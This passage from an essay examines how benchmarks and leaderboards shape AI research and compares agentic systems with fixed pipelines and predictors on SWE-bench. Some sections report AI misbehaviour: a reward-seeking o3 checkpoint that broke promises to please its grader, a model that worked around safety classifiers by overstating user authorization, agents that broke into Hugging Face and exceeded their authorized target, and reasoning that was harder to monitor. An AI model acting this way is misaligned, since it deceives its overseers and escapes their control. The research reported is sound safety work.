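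Dotan and Milli asked why the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won had so much influence. One team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, but the field had not changed direction. ImageNet had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories in 2010, while PASCAL VOC, the established alternative, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Researchers took this result as a sign that deep learning would work on other problems with more data and computing power.

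Dotan and Milli argue that researchers began to compare methods at large scale, which favored deep learning, and that companies then built software and chips that increased its advantage. They illustrate this with two crossing curves. One model does better with little data and the other with a lot, so which one wins depends on how much data the evaluator chooses to use. Their argument is conceptual. They compare ImageNet with earlier contests, but ImageNet differed from those in size and margin of victory as well as visibility, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

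Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers treat a few benchmarks, including ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE, as measures of general progress in vision or language, even though any finite dataset covers only the tasks and examples its builders chose. If researchers believe that a benchmark measures general ability, success on it attracts people who don't care about the specific task. The position paper addresses what benchmarks can validly measure and doesn't estimate how much they changed anyone's plans.

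### Whether the displaced methods were simply worse

Many machine learning researchers see this history as a success. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarking. In the interview collection *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the community might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, or might still not have done so, because the approach carried a stigma that only striking results on a familiar test could overcome.

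In 2017, two prizewinners compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody had a good theory of it. According to Koch and Peterson, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that preferring methods with a theory over methods that work better is like searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there.

Wilson and the critics agree that benchmarks steered the field but disagree about whether it lost anything as a result. If the older methods were worse, ImageNet gave researchers accurate information and they responded sensibly. That would support premise 1 of the argument about non-agentic designs but undermine the complaint in premise 4.

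The evidence favors Wilson on accuracy. Deep learning later succeeded in language, speech and protein structure, which would be surprising if it had merely suited one image dataset. Koch and Peterson note that data scientists still widely use older methods where training a deep network is impractical or where other qualities matter more than accuracy. Koch and Peterson also think it is impossible to know whether a field learns more by concentrating on one approach than by pursuing several. At most, the history probably shows that benchmarks sped up a shift that chips and data were making likely, and hid some of its drawbacks.

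Neural networks were out of favor in 2012, but they produced the kind of answer that ImageNet graded, so one team could change people's minds with a single result. The Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI design does not, by itself, have the same opportunity on SWE-bench or OSWorld.

### Researchers who distrust leaderboards and use them anyway

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for these effects in current practice by interviewing eight computer science researchers: five PhD students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three of the eight worked on natural language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through participants' contacts.

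Pressure to compete on scores depended on the subfield. All three language researchers said that peer reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not report this expectation. Privacy papers, for instance, can rest on a formal proof. One participant described reviewers asking why a paper hadn't used larger models, which the university's computing budget couldn't cover. Benchmarks can also draw some researchers to a topic and push others away from it. Another language researcher responded to crowded leaderboards by looking for gaps in what they covered.

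Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. The distrust seems well supported in this sample, but the widespread use does not. Five of the eight had little or no prior awareness of language model leaderboards, and the interviewer showed participants examples during the interviews. By the paper's own count, only three participants used leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model, while seven relied on recommendations from colleagues.

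A study of eight people can't establish how common any of this is, as Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge. Its participants were academics, and its questions were mostly about choosing a model to use rather than a problem to work on. Still, it casts doubt on the broad version of premise 1, that benchmarks steer all of computer science to the same degree. Their influence seems strongest in the fields where scores decide whether a paper gets published.

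### How large developers gain from a leaderboard's rules

Better evidence about laboratories comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

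"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even when no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each got a score with a random error whose standard deviation was 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real.

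Large developers also got more Arena data. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues tested how much this data helps by training a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is in one sense an upper-end estimate of the benefit, because ArenaHard closely resembles the training data, and the experiment doesn't show that the model became better at anything else.

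Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose that their complaint began with the treatment of their own models. Their counts of private versions and data shares are still useful evidence of how a leaderboard steers laboratories' work. A company that prepares 27 versions for a leaderboard is spending effort on it, although some of that testing may be product research that it would have done elsewhere. The episode shows that a leaderboard affected how a laboratory tuned and selected a model shortly before release, but these data don't show whether it also affected the laboratory's choice of research program.

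The rules also favor large organizations. A small organization with an unusual design would have fewer private attempts and less data to learn from, so its public score might understate how good the design could become.

### What graded training does to a model

Training a model on graded tasks can change what it aims to do as well as what it can do. A model that always passes the grader might be trying to do what its developer wants, or it might have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

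*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for reward-seeking. The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

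The researchers applied this to early and late versions, called checkpoints, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

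For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

A second experiment used harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotes. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, which helps rule out that later checkpoints just absorb any document more readily. The strength of the trend varied by task, and a released model may behave differently because it has had safety training.

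vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the shift. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or a different kind. So far, the evidence for the effect comes mainly from one family of models.

How could a habit spread if nobody set out to reward it? Biologists use the Price equation to track how the average level of a trait changes in a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. If the trait of each individual answer stays fixed, the equation reduces to

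change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and those answers earn the reward 60% of the time, while the others earn it 40% of the time. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training reweights answers in proportion to reward, the trait's share rises by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even if the grader never checks for the trait. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and tracked features of its internal activity. Whether a feature increased or decreased was associated with its initial correlation with reward, though the size of the change differed among features.

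*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for these pressures. It predicts that more varied training, for the same total compute, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 graded attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced only 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts.

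*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Laboratories that want one agent to do well on many benchmarks have good reason to train it in many environments, so they may already be supplying that variety.

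The variety of environments alone doesn't explain why a model would learn to please graders rather than to do what its developers want, since both are useful in every environment. The difference matters when graders are flawed. In the leap-day example, a model that guesses well which date the hidden tests expect will pass more often than a model that picks one of the two defensible dates, so reinforcement learning will strengthen the guessing.

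## What headline model reports contain

Premise 2 is that the most visible benchmarks now reward autonomous multi-step action. We can test this fairly directly by counting the scores of each type in headline reports.

### The counting rule

A benchmark counts here as an agent task if success normally takes a series of actions and the system has to see the result of one before choosing the next. It counts as a single-answer question if one response is normally enough, even a long one. Forecasting and calibration benchmarks score stated probabilities. Safety benchmarks score whether a model avoids harm, stays within its limits or reports honestly on its own work. Tests of hacking skill don't count as safety benchmarks, because a higher score means the model could do more damage.

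Some benchmarks are hard to classify. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, counts as single-answer even when developers allow tools, because a model can attempt the questions without them. Search benchmarks such as BrowseComp also end in a short answer, but finding it takes many searches, so they count as agent tasks. Tests of office work such as GDPval require a finished document, which a model might write in one go or over many steps. These go in a column for mixed or unclear cases, along with indices that combine several benchmarks.

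### What the counts show

For 2023, the count uses the table of standard benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. For late 2024, it uses the main table Anthropic published with its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For late 2025, it uses the main tables published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) has 14 benchmarks. OpenAI now opens its announcements with charts. There were five at the top of its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks charted in the November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra.

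| Release | Agent task | Single-answer question | Forecasting or calibration | Safety | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
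| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In Anthropic's tables, agent tasks made up a quarter of the benchmarks in 2024, more than half in 2025 and nearly four-fifths in 2026. For Fable 5.2, it is unclear whether AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, counts as an agent task. The agent tasks include coding, running business workflows, operating a computer, designing proteins over 24 hours and controlling a simulated robot.

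The GPT-6.2 charts are harder to classify. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as a test of multistep professional work and the Vals Science Index as a test in which models run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. Both are clearly agent tasks. The unclear cases are a legal benchmark, a computer-aided design benchmark, an internal version of GDPval and a composite index.

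Google's table is the main exception. It appeared in the same month as Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 4.5, but four-fifths of its benchmarks consisted of questions, many of them about images, video or long documents. Premise 2 was therefore true of Anthropic in late 2025 but not of Google. The 2026 rows cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can't show whether the premise became true of Google with Gemini 4.

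Part of the shift happened because developers ran out of exam questions hard enough to challenge their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. All six fall between 92.6% and 96.0%, which leaves a developer little to advertise. The model itself also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This explains why developers dropped old question sets, but not why they replaced so many of them with agent tasks. They could have used questions about future events, for instance, which don't run out in the same way.

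The forecasting column is empty in every row. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 advertises the model for forecasting in quantitative finance, but none of the 14 benchmarks scores a forecast. The GPT-4 report did include a plot on calibration, which showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training and matched it less closely afterward. The plot was outside the benchmark table, and calibration didn't become a standard row in later tables.

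These counts are based on treating every benchmark in a table as equally visible, and they depend on which releases are included. Developers also change which results they show. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 did particularly well on a benchmark of professional tasks, and the newsletter AI News listed GDPval among the tests OpenAI highlighted at that launch. OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), and two months later charted results on an internal second version for GPT-6.2. One release is therefore a noisy sample of what a developer cares about. The forecasting column is harder to attribute to noise because it is empty for all seven.

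### ARC-AGI's move from puzzles to games

ARC-AGI shows the change of format within a single family of tests. François Chollet introduced the original in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format and made the puzzles harder.

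ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Suppose a level shows a small shape, a maze and a colored square. The player has to press buttons to find out what moves, guess that the goal is to bring the shape to the square, and then plan a route. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

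A purely predictive system could in principle do the modeling, which means predicting what the game will do next. But the score depends on all four abilities together, so a system that modeled the game very well but had no way to choose moves would get no credit. Under the old format, someone could have used the same system to judge which of several candidate grids was most likely to be right.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says its benchmarks have to advance as AI does. The scores support that explanation. GPT-6 Astra reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so the static puzzles could no longer separate leading models. But the foundation also set out to measure agentic intelligence, which harder static puzzles would not have measured.

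The new format made the harness much more important. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. At medium reasoning effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. The adapted runs were also cheaper because the model needed fewer calls to finish the games.

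OpenAI says the changes better match real-world use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes further than these numbers support. The harness added 37 percentage points, but the model scored 63% without it, and no rival's score in the table came close to that.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Another November post on the same blog reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup. Anthropic's model therefore did better when both used the same setup, but a reader who saw only the 100% would conclude that OpenAI had the best model on this test.

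### What the composite indices combine

Many readers rely on a combined index and never look at the individual benchmarks. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, combined ten evaluations in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning.

Under those weights, a system that matched a 60-point leader in three categories but couldn't attempt the agent tasks would score (60 + 60 + 60 + 0) / 4, or 45. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for the inexpensive GPT-6.2 Sol. The system would look far behind all three, despite matching the leader on most of what the index measures.

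According to Artificial Analysis, the current version, 5.0.1, has nine evaluations, including AA-Briefcase. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 points on version 4.1.1 and 57 on version 5.0.1, a drop of about four points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, so the change of version moved the score by about as much as a new model did. Whoever picks the evaluations therefore has considerable influence over what looks like progress.

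Independent indices can also reveal weaknesses that a developer has no reason to advertise. Artificial Analysis runs a separate Coding Agent Index, on which GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it dropped 14 points on a test of questions about software, where it left out key facts more often. OpenAI had included this index in its September tables, but it is not among the nine benchmarks that Mowshowitz lists for November. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second in the Intelligence Index even though its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, was 59%.

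Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no fixed weights. At its launch in late 2025 it drew on about 40 benchmarks. Most were question sets, and a smaller number, such as OSWorld, were agent tasks. Epoch fits one capability number C to each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a to each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is two units higher and the slope is 1, it should score 88%. The method can compare models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link those benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on this index.

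The slope matters for non-agentic designs. A benchmark's slope is steep if its scores rise with scores on the other benchmarks, and nearly flat if they don't. If calibration or honesty varied independently of general ability, a benchmark for it would have a nearly flat slope, and Epoch could add it with barely any effect on a model's capability number. This is reasonable for an index of general capability, but the number would then do little to show that a model is well calibrated.

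### Where developers put their safety results

Developers do run safety tests, despite the empty safety column, but they put most of the results in the technical document that accompanies the headline report, often called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day as the model, has sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on AI self-improvement, and on safeguards and threat modeling. Much of such a card covers how dangerous a model's abilities are rather than how the model behaves.

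System cards also report unfavorable findings about model behavior. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1's overall misaligned behavior was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5's, though better than Mythos 5's. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A single safety row in a headline table would have shown the regression without these details.

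Release announcements discuss safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) raises it in the introduction and has a section on it after those on coding, cybersecurity and science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a safety section just before the prices. In both, readers can compare models by their main benchmark scores without reaching the safety results.

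The introduction to the GPT-6 Astra announcement calls the model OpenAI's most aligned and cites a test based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In that test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The full results at the end of that announcement have 40 rows. By the rule above, 16 are agent tasks, 10 are single-answer questions, six are safety measures and eight are mixed or unclear. Safety results can therefore be prominent, at least when they are good. GPT-6 Astra did better in all five safety rows that include an earlier model. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and reported this in the text, but none of the 40 rows shows it.

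The safety rows are also much less useful for comparing companies. Of the 34 other rows, 26 include a score for at least one competitor's model, but only one of the six safety rows does. Four of the six are internal benchmarks, which other developers may be unable to run. Customers can see that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor on these tests but learn little about whether it is safer than Claude.

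The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, found the same pattern across developers. Leading companies reported results on many of the same capability benchmarks but mostly used different ones for safety, fairness and truthfulness. The 2025 edition again found that standardized evaluations in these areas were rare. This is partly a coordination problem, because a company that adopts a safety benchmark alone has no other companies' scores to compare with its own.

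Headline tables can show that a safeguard lowers a model's score without showing how much harm it prevents. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards that send many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The safeguards appear in the table only as a loss of 0.7 points, because no row measures how many harmful requests they stopped. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks and the protein design benchmark, Anthropic's table gives the score for Mythos, which only approved organizations can use.

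Some outside testers now combine behavior and capability in the same index. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes an alignment score in its GDPx benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on it, about four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz quotes these results but still considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it tends to pursue what an AI grader would reward instead of what the user wanted.

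## Whether non-agentic systems can compete on agent benchmarks

Premise 3 is that non-agentic designs either cannot enter agent benchmarks or score poorly on them. A benchmark can disadvantage a design in four ways, and each requires different evidence.

- Exclusion: the format gives the design no way to enter. A system that only outputs probabilities can't click a button.
- Low scores: the design can enter but solves fewer tasks than agents do.
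- Lack of recognition: the design scores well, but nobody can tell from the leaderboard that it is non-agentic.
- Unscored usefulness: the design does something valuable that the grader doesn't check, such as warning that a patch will probably fail.

Most of the evidence comes from bug fixing, where researchers have built competitive systems that never let the model choose the next step.

### Agentless, a fixed pipeline

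In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether repairing software requires an autonomous agent. Their system, also called Agentless, takes every bug through the same three phases: locating the fault, writing repairs and validating them. A language model responds to a prompt at each step, and ordinary code determines which prompt comes next.

To locate the fault, the program gives the model the issue and a list of the project's files, and the model selects the suspicious ones. A separate search finds files whose code resembles the text of the issue, and the program combines the two lists into a shortlist of three. The model then selects the relevant classes and functions in those files from their headers alone, and uses their full code to identify the places to edit. The program samples this last answer four times, because different samples may find different parts of the fault.

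For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten small edits, which gives 40 candidate patches. It also writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program discards tests that don't show the bug in the original code and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the least. If any of those also pass the reproduction test, it keeps only them. It then submits the most common remaining patch.

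With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. This was a higher score than any open-source agent's. SWE-agent, from the benchmark's creators, solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per task. Eight closed-source systems scored higher than Agentless, reaching up to 43%, although one of them was built on an earlier version of Agentless.

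The leading closed-source agents had a clear advantage on issues that contained no clue about where the fault was. An agent can use one search result to guide the next search, while Agentless runs through its fixed steps only once.

### Whole projects in one prompt

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, removed most of the pipeline as well. They point out that a system working on SWE-bench has access to the complete project from the start, so a model that can read it all at once doesn't need to explore.

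DirectSolve puts as much of the project as possible into one prompt, for models that can read one or two million tokens. Only 21% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified fit into two million tokens unedited. Removing comments, test files and files in other programming languages raises this to 85%. For projects that are still too large, the model ranks the files based on their names and folders, and DirectSolve leaves out the lowest-ranked files. The prompt asks the model to copy out the relevant code, reason step by step and write a patch. DirectSolve collects eight patches and uses tests and a majority vote to pick one, much as Agentless does.

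The reasoning step mattered a great deal. On a sample of 100 tasks, removing it cut the success rate from 32% to 9%.

On the full benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38.0% of the tasks with DirectSolve, 32.0% with an adapted version of Agentless, and 18.8% with CodeAct, an agent from the OpenHands project. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 50.8%, 47.8% and 46.4%. The comparison with CodeAct somewhat favors DirectSolve, which chose from eight patches while CodeAct had one attempt. DirectSolve also cost more, at about $2.60 per task, against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless, though reusing the stored prompt for later questions about the same code could cut its cost to about $0.73.

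Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't read a whole project, so Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose six files and Claude write the patch. This combination solved 48.6% of the tasks, well below the 58.0% OpenHands reported for its agent with the same Claude model.

### How agents pulled ahead

That result was an early sign of a wider gap. The table compares the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with and without an agent loop. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for models in both kinds of harness. NVIDIA's model card *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* adds pipeline scores for several models from 2025, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives Kimi K2's main score.

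| Model | No agent loop | Candidate patches | Agent, one attempt | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 40 | 49.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% | 8 | 58.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 1 | 65.8% | NVIDIA; *Kimi K2* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 1 | 72.7% | NVIDIA; Yang and colleagues |

The pipeline scores hardly changed while the agent scores rose by more than 20 points. Part of the difference comes from the number of patches. Yang and colleagues' own model, Kimi-Dev, improved from 48.0% to 60.4% when its pipeline used 40 patches and 40 tests instead of one of each. The same improvement would bring Kimi K2 to about 64%, almost level with its agent score, but would leave Claude Sonnet 4 about ten points behind. This adjustment favors the pipelines, because agents can also make several attempts and choose among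 them.

Kimi-Dev's 60.4% was the best score for a fixed workflow when Yang and colleagues published it in September 2025. *XFlow* (2026) reports that by June 2026, a minimal agent loop with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 77.4%. The models differ, so the 17-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the loop alone.

Fixed pipelines are still used partly as a way to train agents. Their separate steps are easier to grade than a run of 100 actions that gets only a single pass or fail at the end. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training and testing a model with a simplified version of Agentless. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that such training also improved the next model's results as an agent, and describes further training in an agent harness with up to 200 turns per task.

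An agent loop can make results worse. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write missing functions in Django, a web framework. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.6 without a loop, 39.6 with a loop of ten steps and 63.5 with 75 steps. A smaller model from the same family improved with a loop, scoring 5.9 without one and 24.5 with ten steps. Whether a loop helps therefore depends on the task and the model.

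### Agentic models in fixed harnesses

Agentless shows that a harness can compete without giving the model control. It provides little evidence about models without goals, because GPT-4o is the same model whether it runs in Agentless or in SWE-agent.

Kimi-Dev's developers first trained it toward an outcome within a fixed pipeline, rewarding it when its patches passed the tests. They then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 recorded runs of another model acting as an agent. Working as an agent, it solved 48.6% of the tasks in one attempt and kept benefiting from extra turns beyond the 70th. Habits learned in the pipeline, such as checking its own reasoning, seem to have carried over.

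A fixed workflow can also contain agents. In *TDFlow* (2025), the program sets the order of the steps, but a separate agent with its own tools carries out each one. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) sorts 99 SWE-bench Verified entries by who controls the work. The best fixed workflow with several agents scored 75.2%, the best single agent with full freedom scored 73.2%, and the best of the 14 entries with no agents scored 50.8%. Many of those 14 used older models, so their low median of 24.7% is weak evidence about the design.

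Yang and colleagues also ran the closest available experiment on goal-directed training. They took versions of one model from different stages of training, fine-tuned each on the same agent runs and tested them in the same harness. The original model succeeded in about 39% of attempts, and the version trained with reinforcement learning in about 48%. But a version with only extra predictive training, mostly on code repairs, came close to the reinforcement learning version after fine-tuning on 200 agent runs. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to predict text. None of these versions is a good stand-in for LawZero's Predictor, since all of them learned to imitate an agent before the test.

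Non-agentic entries are hard to recognize on leaderboards. SWE-bench doesn't require entrants to describe their systems, and Martinez and Franch couldn't classify 16 of the 99 entries. One company's founder had to explain on social media that its entry was a workflow engine and not a "Coding Agent." OpenAI used the Agentless pipeline to demonstrate GPT-4o and o1 on SWE-bench, so some of the pipeline's most prominent results were presented as scores for OpenAI's models.

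### A predictor that chooses among patches

Suppose a language model writes five candidate patches for the leap-day bug. A predictor estimates the probability that each will pass the hidden tests, and a short program submits the patch with the highest estimate.

| Patch | Estimated chance of passing |
|---|---|
| A | 15% |
| B | 62% |
| C | 40% |
| D | 8% |
| E | 55% |

If the estimates are accurate, choosing a patch at random would succeed 36% of the time, and submitting patch B would succeed 62% of the time. That 26-point gain counts toward the whole system's benchmark score.

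The score depends only on which patch comes first. A predictor that gave B 99% and E 98% would get the same score, although its confidence would be badly wrong.

Better selection could considerably improve real systems. Agentless produced at least one working patch for 126 of the 300 tasks but submitted a working one for only 96. A perfect selector would have raised its score from 32% to 42%, though no selector can help when every candidate patch is wrong. A majority vote alone would have solved 77 tasks, so using tests to choose among patches had already added 19. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, perfect selection could have raised DirectSolve's score from 50.8% to 60.2%.

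Components of this kind are common. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) lists five projects that use a verifier to choose among several attempts. Martinez and Franch describe AgentScope, whose developers trained an open model to pick the best of several attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentScope reached 63.4%, and no other entry using that Claude model scored higher. But agents produced the attempts, so the leaderboard counted the selector's contribution as part of an agent's score.

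In the leap-day example, whether the whole system is an agent depends on the program around the predictor. If the predictor was trained only for accuracy, it has no preference among the patches. The program does, since it always submits the patch most likely to pass, but it makes one choice and stops. With so few available actions, it is closer to a sorting tool than an autonomous agent. The system would become an agent if the program kept applying patches, reading the error messages and requesting new candidates until the tests passed.

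The benchmark also rewards asking the predictor whether a patch will pass the hidden tests, rather than whether it fixes the reported bug. A program that searches thousands of patches will tend to find ones the predictor overrates, so a predictor that works well for choosing among five patches may be less reliable for choosing among 5,000.

### Tasks that need feedback

Bug fixing suits fixed pipelines because the project is available in advance. Jiang and colleagues contrast bug fixing with visiting a new website or operating a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, where a system has to act to get the information it needs.

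Suppose a server has a fault, and each of the first three repairs reveals one of ten equally likely new faults. A single list of repairs written in advance has a one in 1,000 chance of matching all three new faults. A plan covering every possibility would need 1,000 branches, and each further round would multiply that by ten. A program that reads each fault and works out the next repair would be shorter, but it would be an agent.

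METR similarly describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. It also excludes long tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, so longer tasks in its suite should tend to need more feedback.

But METR also notes that agents "often can write code in one shot rather than iteratively," which is one reason they finish faster than people. Yang and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of Kimi-Dev as an agent on SWE-bench Verified, checking its code after it wrote its first fix but before it reran the tests. By then, 605 runs already had a working patch, and 718 had one by the end. About 84% of the final successes therefore didn't need feedback on the fix itself. The agent had already explored the project and tried to reproduce the bug, so these weren't one-shot solutions to the whole task.

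Fixed pipelines can use some feedback. Agentless runs tests before choosing a patch. PatchPilot, another entry on the leaderboard, scored 64.6% and sends partly correct patches back for revision along with their test results. Martinez and Franch classify PatchPilot as a single agent in a human-designed workflow because the model has some freedom within and between the stages. Designers have to leave more decisions to the system when a task depends more on unpredictable results.

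On OSWorld, a predictor could estimate which of several proposed clicks is most likely to lead to completing the task, and a program could perform that click, take a new screenshot and repeat. The predictor could then contribute to the score, but only as part of an agent.

### A predictor that checks an agent's actions

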